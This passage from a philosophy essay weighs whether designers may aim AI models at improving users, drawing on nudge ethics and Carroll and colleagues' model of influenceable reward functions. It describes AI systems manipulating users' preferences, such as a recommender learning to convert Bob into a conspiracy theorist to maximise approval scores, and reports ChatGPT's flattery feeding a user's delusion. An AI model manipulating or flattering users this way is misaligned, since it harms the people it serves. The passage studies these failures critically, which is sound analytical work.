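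The argument applies most easily to an assistant that the state adopts. If a public school or a benefits office relies on an assistant, the state's duty plausibly covers the assistant's purpose. Applying the argument to a firm's assistant would require showing that the assistant has become much like a basic institution. Kniess observes in *Libertarian paternalism and the problem of preference architecture* that our surroundings affect both the choices we make and the preferences we adopt in the first place. If a single assistant helped most of a country's people with their schoolwork, job applications and medical questions, it could affect both on a scale that no magazine can.

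Even then, it wouldn't follow that every assistant must be neutral. A country with several partisan newspapers can treat its readers fairly even if none of them is impartial. Rawls's argument might require variety among assistants, and a way to switch between them, before it required each to be neutral. A firm that advertised its assistant as impartial would have a more ordinary reason not to favour a way of life, since it had promised not to.

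### Parents and their children

Matthew Clayton applies Rawls's idea to the family in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006). He argues that although parents can't avoid influencing their children, they can still wrong them by enrolling them in a contested creed, for example by baptising them and bringing them up as believers. He thinks parental power resembles political power because children don't choose it, can't escape it, and feel its effects all their lives. He concludes that parents should guide their children by principles that the children could later accept whatever view of life they come to hold. Teaching a child to treat other people justly passes this test. A father who sings hymns around the house because he loves them will influence his daughter, but Clayton's objection applies only if he sings them to make her a believer.

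Many readers will think Clayton is wrong about religious upbringing. If they are right, there is at least one case in which people may aim their unavoidable influence at the good as they see it. But that case would be a weak precedent for software companies. We let parents decide so much in large part because they are responsible for a particular child whom they know and love, and a firm has no such relationship with its customers.

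Even if Clayton is right, his argument doesn't yet cover adults who use assistants, because adults arrive with views of their own and can argue back or leave. To extend it to them, someone would have to show that an assistant's influence gets past these defences, perhaps because it builds up over months in amounts too small to notice. The argument needs less added when the users are children. Their parents could also complain, since the firm would be bringing up their children in its creed instead of theirs.

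### Two assistants and a nurse

Suppose two firms sell assistants, and using either one for a year makes people more patient readers by the same amount. The first assistant gives long answers because accurate answers to its users' questions tend to be long. The second gives identical answers because its designers trained it to make users more patient.

Users of the two firms' assistants have the same experience as long as they keep reading. The difference appears when a nurse on a night shift asks for the answer in one line. The first firm has no reason to mind. Its engineers will make short answers accurate if they can, and if the nurse becomes less patient, they haven't failed at anything they were trying to do. Her request is a setback for the second firm, so its designers have a reason to try another method, such as putting the crucial figure in the last paragraph or having the assistant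 compliment people who read to the end. If she finds a way around that, they have a reason to try something else. A system rewarded in training for making users patient might even find such methods without anyone choosing them.

This helps clarify what Hausman and Welch mean by imposing one's will. The second firm wants the nurse to turn out a certain way, so her resistance becomes an obstacle to overcome. The first firm also has an aim, which is to give accurate answers, and a user who wants it to confirm a false belief may find it stubborn. But the firm can achieve that aim even if the nurse ignores the answers.

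The designers of the second assistant could remove much of the difference by making it give short answers as soon as anyone asks for them and try nothing further. The method also matters. Hiding the figure at the end could be manipulative on Klenk's account, but telling the nurse that the details affect the dose need not be.

The second firm's aim also implies a criticism of her judgement. The first firm can explain the length of its answers by referring to drugs and doses, but the second has to say that she reads too hastily. She may know very well how much time a question deserves at three in the morning. Gingerich (2015) reports that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron finds "an element of insult" in Sunstein's approach to nudging. Hausman and Welch think that organised efforts to shape citizens' choices are disrespectful even when those citizens reason badly.

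How insulting this is depends on what the designers think. If they believe phones have made everyone impatient, themselves included, it is not very insulting. A friend who thinks you rush things can also say so without offence, but she says it to your face, so you can tell her she's wrong.

The nurse can't do that, because she can't tell which of the two assistants she is using. Schmidt observes that companies rarely publish their whole marketing strategy and sometimes mislead people about it, as when a firm says that automatic renewal is for its customers' convenience. If the second firm did publish its aim, its users would be better placed than the first firm's in one respect, because they could ask whoever decided that they should become more patient to defend that decision. Nobody at the first firm made such a decision, although the firm might still have to answer for an effect it foresaw.

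The nurse can take her business elsewhere, and defenders of markets would say that this gives her control. Schmidt thinks this control is weak. A firm that loses a customer seldom learns why, so the second firm wouldn't know whether the nurse disliked the length of the answers, the price, or being improved. Successful influence also tends to reward whoever exerts it. Users who have become patient may start to like long answers and stay, and the firm will take their loyalty as a sign that it was right.

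Schmidt wants democratic governments to limit what companies can do here. He suggests, for example, that they require internet firms to set stricter privacy defaults, and he thinks the threat of regulation is sometimes enough. A comparable rule for assistants might require firms to disclose any change in users that they train an assistant to produce, and to let users switch that influence off. With such a switch, the nurse would be like the man who can ask for his key back. Schmidt's argument therefore applies more strongly to firms than to elected governments, whereas Rawls's applies to governments and mostly not to firms.

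### How much the objection weighs

A reason against aiming at people's improvement may be outweighed by reasons in favour. Ivanković and Moles describe their opponents as holding that it is at least *pro tanto* wrong to arrange choices for their effects, meaning that this always counts against doing it but can be outweighed. Hausman and Welch think the law is sometimes right to make people wear seat belts for their own good. Hausman (2022) went further in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, which defends a standard for judging when people are choosing badly, as part of a case for some nudges of the kind he had criticised.

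Patience is a modest benefit, and a nurse on a night shift may be no better off for having more of it. In her case, the reason against the aim probably outweighs the reason for it. But suppose ChatGPT's designers had trained it to try to weaken beliefs like the one Allan Brooks formed about his formula. When he dismissed its first doubts, it would have urged him to show the formula to a mathematician, and if he refused, it would have tried something else.

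Such a design has the features that critics dislike. Its designers would have judged that a user's thinking had gone wrong and wanted him to change his mind, and the assistant would have tried another approach when he resisted. Most people would still want it built that way. Brooks could hardly complain that the assistant was designed to help him recover, though he could still complain if it had lied to him or if the company had kept the policy secret.

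Critics can accept this and still object to the assistant that trains people to be patient. Brooks had far more to lose than the nurse, and his judgement about the matter at hand had failed, while hers was sound. Assistants influence their users in both cases, so influence can't explain why one aim is acceptable and the other isn't.

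## The reply that foresight removes the difference

The firm that never set out to make the nurse patient may have known that its long answers would have that effect. If it did, Ivanković and Moles would see much less difference between the two firms than the critics do. They argue that a manager who already knows what customers will eat under every possible arrangement can't avoid controlling what they eat. In their view, there is little moral difference for her between changing the arrangement and leaving it alone, or between intending its effects and merely foreseeing them.

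### Three managers

Their version of Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can predict what people will choose under each layout open to her, including a random one and the one already there. A customer accuses her of manipulating him. Carolyn answers that she had to pick some layout and would have known roughly what any of them would do. He can still ask her to justify the direction in which she steers people, but Ivanković and Moles think he can't blame her merely for choosing a layout with its effects in mind.

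Naïve Bill has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effects of just one layout. If he tries that layout, the customer can fairly complain, because Bill could have used any other layout without knowing its effects.

Bill and Carolyn both control where the food goes. To control what customers then eat, a manager also has to know how the layout will affect them. Bill controls what they eat only if he uses his one insight, whereas Carolyn controls it whatever she does, even if she leaves the food where it is. Ivanković and Moles think control over what customers eat is the kind that critics find disturbing.

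They then imagine that the customer organises a protest and Carolyn loses her job. The clueless staff who remain happen to lay out the food almost exactly as she did. James, who knows as much as Carolyn, takes over, sees what effect the layout will have, and happily leaves it untouched. The customer seems to have just as much to complain about under James as under Carolyn.

James is a good example against the idea that people who know the effects of doing nothing aren't responsible for them. He is less useful for comparing an aim with a side effect, because he likes the layout and may well be keeping it for its effects. Suppose instead that he has no interest in what people eat and keeps the layout because moving the counters would be expensive. He still knows how it will affect what they eat, but a critic could say that he isn't trying to get anyone to eat anything.

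Some critics might suspect that deliberate influence is at least stronger than accidental influence. Ivanković and Moles reply that this varies from case to case. If an earlier manager had, without thinking about behaviour, put the desserts where few people could resist them, Carolyn could weaken the influence on her customers by moving the desserts. Likewise, an assistant that flatters people by accident could influence them more strongly than one trained to suggest a second opinion.

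### How much the manager has to know

Carolyn needs only "a fairly good idea" of what each layout will do. At a minimum, she has a good record of predicting which food a change will promote most and which it will hold back most. She may sometimes be wrong, and she needn't quantify her predictions. Suppose she wants to promote a vegan dish to customers who mostly eat meat. She realises they may notice the steering and resist if the dish has the most prominent spot, so she gives it the second most prominent one.

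Carolyn's predictions concern groups. Casino designers can arrange for most gamblers to lose money, but they can't predict whether a particular gambler will pull a lever. Similarly, Carolyn doesn't know what the disgruntled customer will have for lunch.

She does have to know the effects of all her options. Ivanković and Moles describe a manager, Bridget, who can predict the effects of several layouts but not of the rest. Their argument doesn't cover her, because she could still pick a layout whose effects she doesn't know. But someone with few options needs no expertise. A prison warden may have only green paint, and may have good evidence that green walls calm inmates while the current red ones rouse them. He will knowingly influence the inmates whether or not he paints the walls.

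The argument is strongest where nothing exists yet, as with a new building or a new regulation that needs a default. A manager in Carolyn's position could try to defend herself by saying she had left things alone, but an architect with an empty site can't. The question of whether acting is worse than not acting therefore doesn't arise for the architect.

### Asking people to think, or drawing lots

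The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell objected in 2005 that people can overcome such influences. Just asking them to give reasons for a choice, for example, can make them less sensitive to how it is framed. Ivanković and Moles don't dispute this, but they doubt that it can work everywhere. In their example, Carolyn puts up posters about how a cafeteria can influence its customers, and has her staff prompt students to think about their choices. Jeff, a final-year student, follows this advice for a while. Then exams and his social life take over, he stops noticing the posters, and the layout affects him again. He can reflect on some of his choices, but not all of them.

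A notice above a chat window would probably do no better than Carolyn's posters. Reflection has a further weakness here, because a user who reflects on an assistant's advice may do so by asking the assistant.

Drawing lots seems to avoid the problem more fully, since Wilkinson's random layout leaves nobody under another person's control. Ivanković and Moles reply that it is often hard to imagine what this would involve. A landscape architect can't easily randomise a park, and a doctor can't easily randomise how she explains a diagnosis. Even a feasible lottery can be dangerous. Iron-enriched food would benefit most customers but could seriously harm those with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up and damages the organs. A manager who draws lots among all possible layouts might have to accept one that promotes this food. If she excludes that layout, she is already choosing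 by effects, and Ivanković and Moles ask why she shouldn't also exclude the layouts that do no good.

One answer is that checking for harm, Verbeek's minimum, doesn't commit designers to improving anyone. They could reject every version of an assistant that encourages delusions and choose among the rest by accuracy, by cost or even by lot.

An organisation could also keep people with Carolyn's knowledge away from such decisions, or forbid them to use it. Grill thinks this will get harder as more people learn about behavioural psychology, and that it would be hard to check whether designers obeyed. Ivanković and Moles concede that an organisation can sometimes remove the knowledgeable designer, and that this lends some support to the critics' distinction. They think doing so would usually not be worth it, because people would lose help with their health and finances, and firms could still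 exploit people's weaknesses for profit.

### No preferred direction

Ivanković and Moles compare two school cafeterias to show that their argument favours no particular goal. A knowledgeable manager has arranged one to promote healthy foods that students would otherwise overlook, while nobody arranged the other with behaviour in mind. The argument establishes only that the second cafeteria deserves no credit for its lack of intent. A manager who wanted to sell more cake could use the same argument to answer the objection that the layout was designed to influence people, though customers could still object to that goal.

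Ivanković and Moles even allow that a manager might have to justify her layout with reasons that the people affected could accept. A follower of Rawls could therefore agree that designers may choose an assistant with its effects in mind, but still deny that they may favour one contested way of life over another. So the argument, if it works, is a better answer to Hausman and Welch, who object to calculated influence itself, than to someone who objects to particular aims.

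### What knowledge forces on a designer

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby makes a related claim in her 2021 book *Good Ethics and Bad Choices*, which Ivanković and Moles quote. She argues that once we know from behavioural science how a setting affects choice, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". We have to arrange the setting somehow, and we can no longer say we didn't know what would happen.

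Foreseeing an effect removes the excuse of ignorance, but it doesn't make the effect one's aim. Suppose a woman has to choose between two jobs and can't help knowing that one of them will disappoint her father. Perhaps she ought to consider that, but if she takes the job for the salary, she hasn't taken it in order to disappoint him. Similarly, a firm that only wants its answers to be accurate can foresee that they will influence users without aiming at that influence.

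Grill sees nothing wrong with intended influence as such. His example is a warning sign by a power station. Whoever puts up the sign intends to change what people do, and nobody minds. Choosing the more effective of two signs doesn't make it wrong either. He allows that untouched wilderness may have a special value because nobody designed it to influence us, but most of us live in places that people designed for us. In such places, he argues, leaving a setting as it is needs as much justification as changing it, provided that the change imposes no burden.

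The warning sign is a good counterexample to the view that intending to influence people always counts against an action. But the sign works by openly naming the danger, and its readers already want to avoid electrocution. Critics could give up that general view and still object to designers who try to change someone's character by means she can't see.

Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, responds more directly to the critics' complaint that a designer who intentionally shapes a choice substitutes her judgement for the chooser's. Pedersen argues that because designers will contribute to people's choices whatever they do, they may consider which choices they are contributing to. Whether they want to contribute to someone's behaviour is often legitimately theirs to decide, so they can decide it without taking over someone else's decision.

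A dinner host who knows that a guest is trying to drink less might leave the whisky in the cupboard. He is deciding what part he wants to play in the guest's drinking, not how much the guest should drink, and the guest can still ask for a glass. Similarly, a firm might decide that it doesn't want its assistant to encourage gambling, and it would be odd to say that this decision belonged to the gambler.

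This reasoning works best for people who decline to contribute to something, and is less convincing when a designer sets out to produce a trait. The firm is entitled to decide how long the assistant's answers are, but not how patient the nurse should be, which is up to her. Yet a firm could describe almost any attempt to change her as a decision about its own contribution. Pedersen's dissertation, *The imprudence trilemma*, also maintains that a person's own good is a relevant, though not always decisive, reason for interfering with her voluntary choices. Readers who reject that claim can still accept the point about the host.

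### Double effect

Ivanković and Moles are more cautious about intention than about inaction. They suggest that whether designers intend an effect matters less when the designers are reasonably certain of it. They don't say how much less, and leave the burden of proof with anyone who thinks intention still affects what is permissible.

The *doctrine of double effect* implies that there is a moral difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, under the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. In the usual example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. Another kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy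 into surrendering. According to the doctrine, the first pilot may be justified even if the second is not.

Both pilots know what will happen. People who accept the doctrine therefore already believe that an aim can differ from a side effect even when the person acting fully foresees both, so learning how much Carolyn knows won't change their minds.

A well-known weakness of the doctrine is that people can describe their intentions very narrowly. The second pilot might claim that he needs the civilians only to look dead until the war is over. McMahan (1994) observes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine will permit anything if we accept descriptions this narrow. Similarly, a firm that trains its assistant to keep people talking could claim that it wanted only their messages and that their loneliness was a side effect.

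Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the doctrine to deal with this. On his version, it counts against an action if the agent deliberately involves people in something to serve his purpose and they are harmed as a result, even if he didn't intend the harm. Quinn thinks such actions are harder to justify because they involve an offensive presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes". The firm did intend its users to keep talking, which made them lonely. The neighbours whom its data centre keeps awake have a weaker complaint of this sort, because the firm's purposes don't involve them. McMahan criticises Quinn's version, while *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) defends a later one that builds on it.

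Quinn's doctrine concerns harm, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that makes people more patient and harms nobody. Critics could use his rationale to say that the firm treats the nurse's character as available for its purposes. But this only restates their objection and doesn't explain why it should hold when everyone benefits.

However, attempts to benefit people sometimes harm a few of them. Suppose that designers train an assistant to get users to spend more time with their families, and some of those users have violent relatives. On Quinn's version, the resulting harm would be harder to justify than the same harm from an assistant whose designers had no such plan. Ivanković and Moles accept that intention might matter where someone uses a harm as a means to a good effect, and they note that none of their examples involves this. An assistant that frightened a student about her exam to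 make her study would be using harm in this way.

T. M. Scanlon, a prominent critic of the doctrine, argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's intentions don't usually determine whether she may do something. They matter more for judging how she made the decision and what it means for her relations with others. This fits how people make decisions. If Carolyn wonders whether she may move the fruit, she will think about her customers and what she owes them, and it would be strange for her to examine her motives instead. If Scanlon is right, the complaint against a designer who aims to improve people may be a criticism of her attitude and not a reason to forbid the design.

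Even then, users like the nurse would have a reason to care about a firm's aims, because those aims are evidence of what the firm will do next.

### The chairman and the environment

Ivanković and Moles cite an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe to support the claim that foreseeing an effect can be morally like intending it. Knobe gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park (*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, 2003). In one version, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. The other version is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

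When the programme did harm, 82 per cent of readers said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. When it did good, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern among 42 people who read about a lieutenant ordering his men up a hill. If the order sent them into the enemy's line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. If it took them out of the line of fire, 70 per cent said he had not done so intentionally. Across the two experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise, on a scale from 0 to 6. *The Knobe Effect* lists later studies that found the same result with other stories, in other cultures and with people of different ages.

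These findings support Ivanković and Moles where the effect is harmful. If a firm knows that its assistant encourages delusions and sells it anyway, few people are likely to accept the excuse that this was never the aim. But the argument for aiming at flourishing concerns benefits, and most people in the experiments distinguished between foreseeing a benefit and bringing it about intentionally. Ivanković and Moles acknowledge this asymmetry in a footnote.

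This doesn't mean the critics win. Knobe's readers gave the chairman little praise for a benefit he didn't care about, and they would presumably have thought better of him if he had wanted to help. So people may see a difference between aiming at a benefit and merely foreseeing it, and prefer the aim. But the environment has no judgement that the chairman could override, so someone who admires him for cleaning up a river might still resent his trying to improve her character.

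It is also unclear how much a study of the word "intentionally" can show about right and wrong. Knobe says that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal". Scanlon (2010), in *Ambiguity of "intention"*, objects that Knobe's conclusion seems to follow only if one overlooks different meanings of "intention". When people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, they may mean that he did it knowingly, not that he was trying to do it.

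### No untouched assistant

Assistants fit the strongest version of Ivanković and Moles's argument in one respect, because designers have no natural assistant to leave alone. A language model starts out as random numbers that produce gibberish. Developers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. They have to make choices at every stage, like an architect with an empty site. Once an assistant is on sale, developers can leave it unchanged, but if they know how it affects people, they are in the same position as James.

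The other requirement is much harder to meet. Carolyn knows what every available layout will do, but designers can train an assistant in countless ways and will never try most of them. At the start of training, they are like Bridget at best. Later, they may have only two finished versions to choose between, both of which they have tried on users. Then they are more like the warden with his green paint, and they can't avoid choosing between known effects.

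Even so, designers know only about the effects they have tested for. A two-week trial might show that one version keeps people talking longer, but not what either version does to their friendships over two years. The same designers could therefore be like Carolyn in their effect on the time people spend and like Bill in their effect on people's character. Since firms have commercial reasons to measure time spent, the argument may currently work better as an excuse for a firm that aims at attention than for one that aims at flourishing.

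The argument also leads to an odd result for designers who can foresee the effects of only one design choice. Suppose that OpenAI's engineers had known that flattery encourages delusions like Allan Brooks's, but had no idea what other changes to ChatGPT would do. Acting on that knowledge would have put them in Bill's position, and Brooks would have had a complaint against them that he wouldn't have had against better-informed engineers. Nobody would take this complaint very seriously, because the harm they were preventing was so great. Ivanković and Moles can accept that, since they say that the requirement to avoid such control weighs less on Bridget as she learns of more good things she could do with it. But then the good the engineers can do justifies their choice, whether or not influence is inevitable.

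Carolyn's food also stays where she puts it, even if Jeff walks past the salad to get the chips at the back. Designers who know what every version of their assistant will do may have to choose its effects, but they can still avoid training it to try again whenever a user resists.

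## Aims limited to what users endorse or to how they reason

Some people accept that designers may aim an assistant's influence, but limit what they may aim at. One proposal allows only changes that users themselves endorse. Another allows designers to improve how users reason, but not to steer them towards particular conclusions. Both would rule out trying to make the nurse on the night shift more patient, because she never asked for that and there was nothing wrong with how she reasoned.

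### Better off, as judged by themselves

The best-known limit based on endorsement is Thaler and Sunstein's test in *Nudge*, that people should end up better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge's success is judged by the chooser's own standards, which partly answers Hausman and Welch's complaint about imposing one's will. If a man asks an assistant to help him drink less, any pressure it puts on him carries out his own will. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on much the same idea when they let users set their own goals.

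The test works best for people who know what they want. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) begins with cases where people already have clear preferences and a nudge helps satisfy them. Suppose a user asks an assistant for the cheapest train to Leeds and it lists that train first. The order influences her choice, but towards what she had already decided she wanted.

Sunstein's next group of cases involves self-control. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order her fast food. She resembles the man who gave his partner the key to the sweet cupboard, except that he had settled in advance how he could get it back. Because Alice can foresee the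 temptation, an assistant could avoid part of the difficulty by asking her, when she first makes the request, what it should do if she changes her mind.

The test works less well in Sunstein's remaining cases, where people would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or where the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they later judge it. Suppose a retired teacher asks an assistant how to fill her week, and she would be equally glad to have joined a choir or taken an allotment. The assistant would pass the test whichever it steered her towards. This hardly matters if its designers don't mind which she picks. But if a seed company were paying them, the test would not stop them from having the assistant steer every teacher like her towards an allotment.

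### When influence changes the judge

Some choices change people so much that they judge the result by new standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that both teach someone what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and change her core preferences and goals. Its example is falling in love for the first time. People can ask an assistant for advice before making such a choice, for example whether to have a child, emigrate or enter a religious order.

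Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test gives no single answer about such decisions, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Suppose one assistant nudges undecided users slightly towards parenthood and another nudges them slightly away. A woman who uses the first may have a daughter and be unable to imagine wanting any other life. Had she used the second, she might have built a life around her work and friends and been just as sure. Either assistant's designers could point to a satisfied user. Paul and Sunstein think a direct measure of welfare might settle which life is better for her, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether anyone can compare such different goods.

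In *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes up a harsher form of the objection, from an earlier paper by Paul and Sunstein. In this version, the test often seems to give the wrong answer because the person approves of the nudge only after it has changed her values. Pettigrew looks for a replacement in his own account of how to make life-changing decisions. Roughly, he thinks a person should weigh what she has valued, what she values now and what she would come to value. Approval created by a nudge would then be one consideration among several. But someone still has to choose the weights, and a designer could choose them to get a particular result.

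Fabian and Dold (2022) report in *Agentic preferences* that several critics regard preferences that depend on the nudge as a serious obstacle to nudging in general. The problem is worse for assistants, because people may talk to them every day for months. Midway through his three weeks of conversations with ChatGPT, Allan Brooks would probably have said it had made his life better. He is now suing OpenAI, so whether he endorsed ChatGPT's influence depends on when he was asked.

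### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. Developers commonly train an AI system with a fixed *reward function*, a rule that scores the system's actions, and the system learns to maximize its total score. In the model, the scores depend on the user's state of mind, including preferences and beliefs. The system's actions can change that state of mind and therefore its later scores.

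The main example is Bob, who doesn't currently want to see conspiracy theories. If the system showed him some, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob objects to it, but every later one scores +100 because by then he wants it.

Suppose that doing nothing scores zero. Over *H* steps, a system that always shows conspiracy material scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2), so it breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three. If developers reward a system at each step by Bob's approval at that moment, the best strategy over more than two steps is therefore to convert him, although he didn't want this and nobody asked for it.

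Carroll and colleagues think that recommendation systems trained on clicks resemble this example, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. The payoffs in the example are invented, and the researchers use it to prove that the failure can happen, not to measure how often it does.

### Which Bob should count

One might fix this by asking a different version of Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system, including approval at each step, and find a serious flaw in each. Four of the other seven closely match positions in the debate about aiming influence.

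If Bob's initial preferences decide every score, each exposure loses the system 100 points, so it leaves him alone. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same standard would have the system keep him one and draw him back in if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when he begins using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is.

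Limiting an assistant to influence that users initially approve of can even lead them away from the preferences they started with. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates the life, which loses him 10 points per step by his new standards, but the assistant keeps encouraging him to satisfy preferences he no longer has. Some readers will think it did right, since Derek had said that happiness wasn't the point, while others will think it should have stopped once he no longer wanted to be a poet.

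**Final approval.** Letting Bob decide at the end makes matters worse, even though people often judge better in hindsight. The converted Bob gives +100 even to the exposure that converted him, so the system now gains by converting him in a single step, with no early loss to make up. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because raters judge an answer only after it may have swayed them.

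The designers might instead treat one of Bob's possible states of mind as the correct one and score everything by it. This is the closest formal counterpart to aiming at flourishing. If they pick the Bob who doesn't believe conspiracy theories, the system leaves him alone if he starts out that way and stops feeding him conspiracy theories if he starts out believing them. Most of us would want both results.

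The model gives no reason to pick that Bob, however. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story, but not the mathematics, can make the influence look desirable. Bob could instead be a boy to whom the system offers violin lessons. He hates the first one (−100), but once he can play, he is glad of every lesson he has (+100). Most people now side with the later Bob. Their judgment depends on what they think about violins and conspiracy theories, or about how a teacher and a video change someone's mind, and none of this appears in the payoffs.

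Users may stop sharing a standard even if it was well chosen. If designers gave priority to Derek's ambition to be a poet, they would produce a man who rejected that ambition. Designers who aim at flourishing could likewise produce users who disagree with them about what flourishing is. They might also start from a theory of the good that no version of the user would accept. Carroll and colleagues exclude such theories because they consider only states of mind that the user could reach.

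**Improvement by every version.** Carroll and colleagues devised the most cautious standard, which lets the system act only if the user, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designers choose one that they can't improve for one version of the user without making it worse for another. The standard permits influence that all the versions welcome, but any version can veto a change. The unconverted Bob vetoes the conspiracy videos, and the boy who hates practising vetoes the violin, so in both stories the system may do nothing at all.

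An assistant that tried to talk Allan Brooks out of his delusion could fail this standard too. While he still believed in his formula, he might have preferred the assistant to stay silent rather than raise doubts, and that preference would have been enough to rule out the attempt. Carroll and colleagues say that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for Bob's video feed but less helpful for a general-purpose assistant that millions of people already use.

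The model also scores what the system does without letting users object directly to how their preferences changed, which matters to the critics of aiming. A woman might be happy to have become religious through reading and conversation, and appalled to learn that a company had arranged it to keep her subscription. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. It suggests that endorsement should cover the method as well as the result, and that designers should seek it before they start, when the user can still refuse. Even then, people can agree only to changes they understand, and someone who has never been a parent doesn't fully understand what she would be agreeing to by becoming one.

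Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it. But a friend usually helps one person at a time and quickly finds out when she has misjudged him.

### A limit on how far users may change

If designers can't identify the right judge, they might still limit how much an assistant changes anyone. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes this as one of several restrictions on AI systems. Kanwal and Tran think preventing all influence on preferences is an implausible goal, so they want designers to govern that influence. Their workshop paper sketches the mathematics and reports no experiment.

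Designers would choose a baseline, such as how the user's preferences would probably develop with minimal intervention. At each step, they would estimate the distance between the preferences they expect with the assistant and those they expect on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting this distance at each step, to restrict how quickly the user changes, and limiting its total over all the steps, to restrict how much the user changes.

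The two limits don't quite do this. Suppose the allowed distance is 5 units at any step and the total allowance is 20. An assistant could still cause a sudden change of 5 units in the first step. The total also counts a lasting change again at every step. If an assistant makes a user 2 units more patient permanently, it uses up its allowance in ten steps, while a craze that moves him 5 units and disappears after three steps uses only 15. Many people would worry more about the craze. Both limits also compare expected preferences, which might not move at all if an assistant were equally likely to drive a user towards either of two opposite extremes.

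These are faults in a first sketch and are probably repairable. The choice of baseline is a deeper problem, because whoever chooses it is already deciding which changes are acceptable. If Brooks's baseline is his life without ChatGPT, an assistant that undid his delusion would be bringing him back towards it, and the limits would allow this. But if he had picked up the delusion somewhere else, the same help would count as influence. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They also suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor.

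A limit on distance does not restrict direction, so Kanwal and Tran add other requirements. An assistant must not, on average, make users more mistaken about facts that shape their preferences. This would protect Bob, at least if the conspiracy theories are false, but not the nurse, who could become more patient without acquiring any false beliefs. Users must also not be too dissatisfied with what happened when they look back on it. Kanwal and Tran measure this by the user's preferences at the end of the period, so this requirement has the same problem as final approval.

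Within these restrictions, the assistant still tries to increase the user's well-being, which Kanwal and Tran take to include objective aspects of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. Their proposal therefore still aims at flourishing, but cautiously. This caution has some value even if nobody can agree on a baseline, because a designer who is wrong about the good does less damage if she can change people only slightly.

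### What people ask for

Designers could also ask users whether they want an assistant to influence them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses an existing survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI system should always behave. The researchers sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Influence was the most widely rejected trait, with 265 people (18 per cent) against it and 12 in favour.

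Their category combines respondents who wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human" with others who objected to political or cultural bias, so the share who mind influence itself must be smaller than 18 per cent. But nobody asked respondents about influence directly, and many who didn't mention it might have objected if asked. The exact figure is also uncertain because two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

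The researchers defined the category as an AI system that actively advances a position and attempts to influence users, so it covers influence with an aim. At least some ordinary users therefore seem to share the critics' objection to aiming influence, and a firm that aimed everyone's assistant at flourishing would be acting without their endorsement. Yet one respondent wanted AI to encourage people to care about others, and another wanted it to urge users in severe distress to seek help, both of which come close to such an aim. A firm that took endorsement seriously would have to treat these people differently from those who wanted to be left to make up their own minds.

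### Questions instead of conclusions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) argues that assistants should help people think without trying to lead them to a particular view. He worries that life is becoming too complicated to manage without AI, but that if AI frames people's choices, they will end up with what he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes to model assistants on a good philosophy tutor.

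Such a tutor makes sure that her student knows the main positions and has faced the hard questions about them. She has views of her own, but the student may never find out what they are. If he considers all the questions and still disagrees with her, she hasn't failed, whereas the firm that wanted the nurse to become patient would fail if the nurse didn't.

Koralus uses an example about food to explain what the tutor is trying to achieve. He is in a hurry and opens a delivery app with an enormous menu. Left alone, he would order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would stand by that choice if he thought about his health or the delivery time. The designer then adds a large sign showing what is most popular today. Koralus feels he is missing out and orders that. He would not stand by this choice if he thought about it, because popularity isn't what he cares about. On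 his account, a judgement is in good order if the person would keep it whichever reasonable questions he went on to consider. He calls this *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for questioning.

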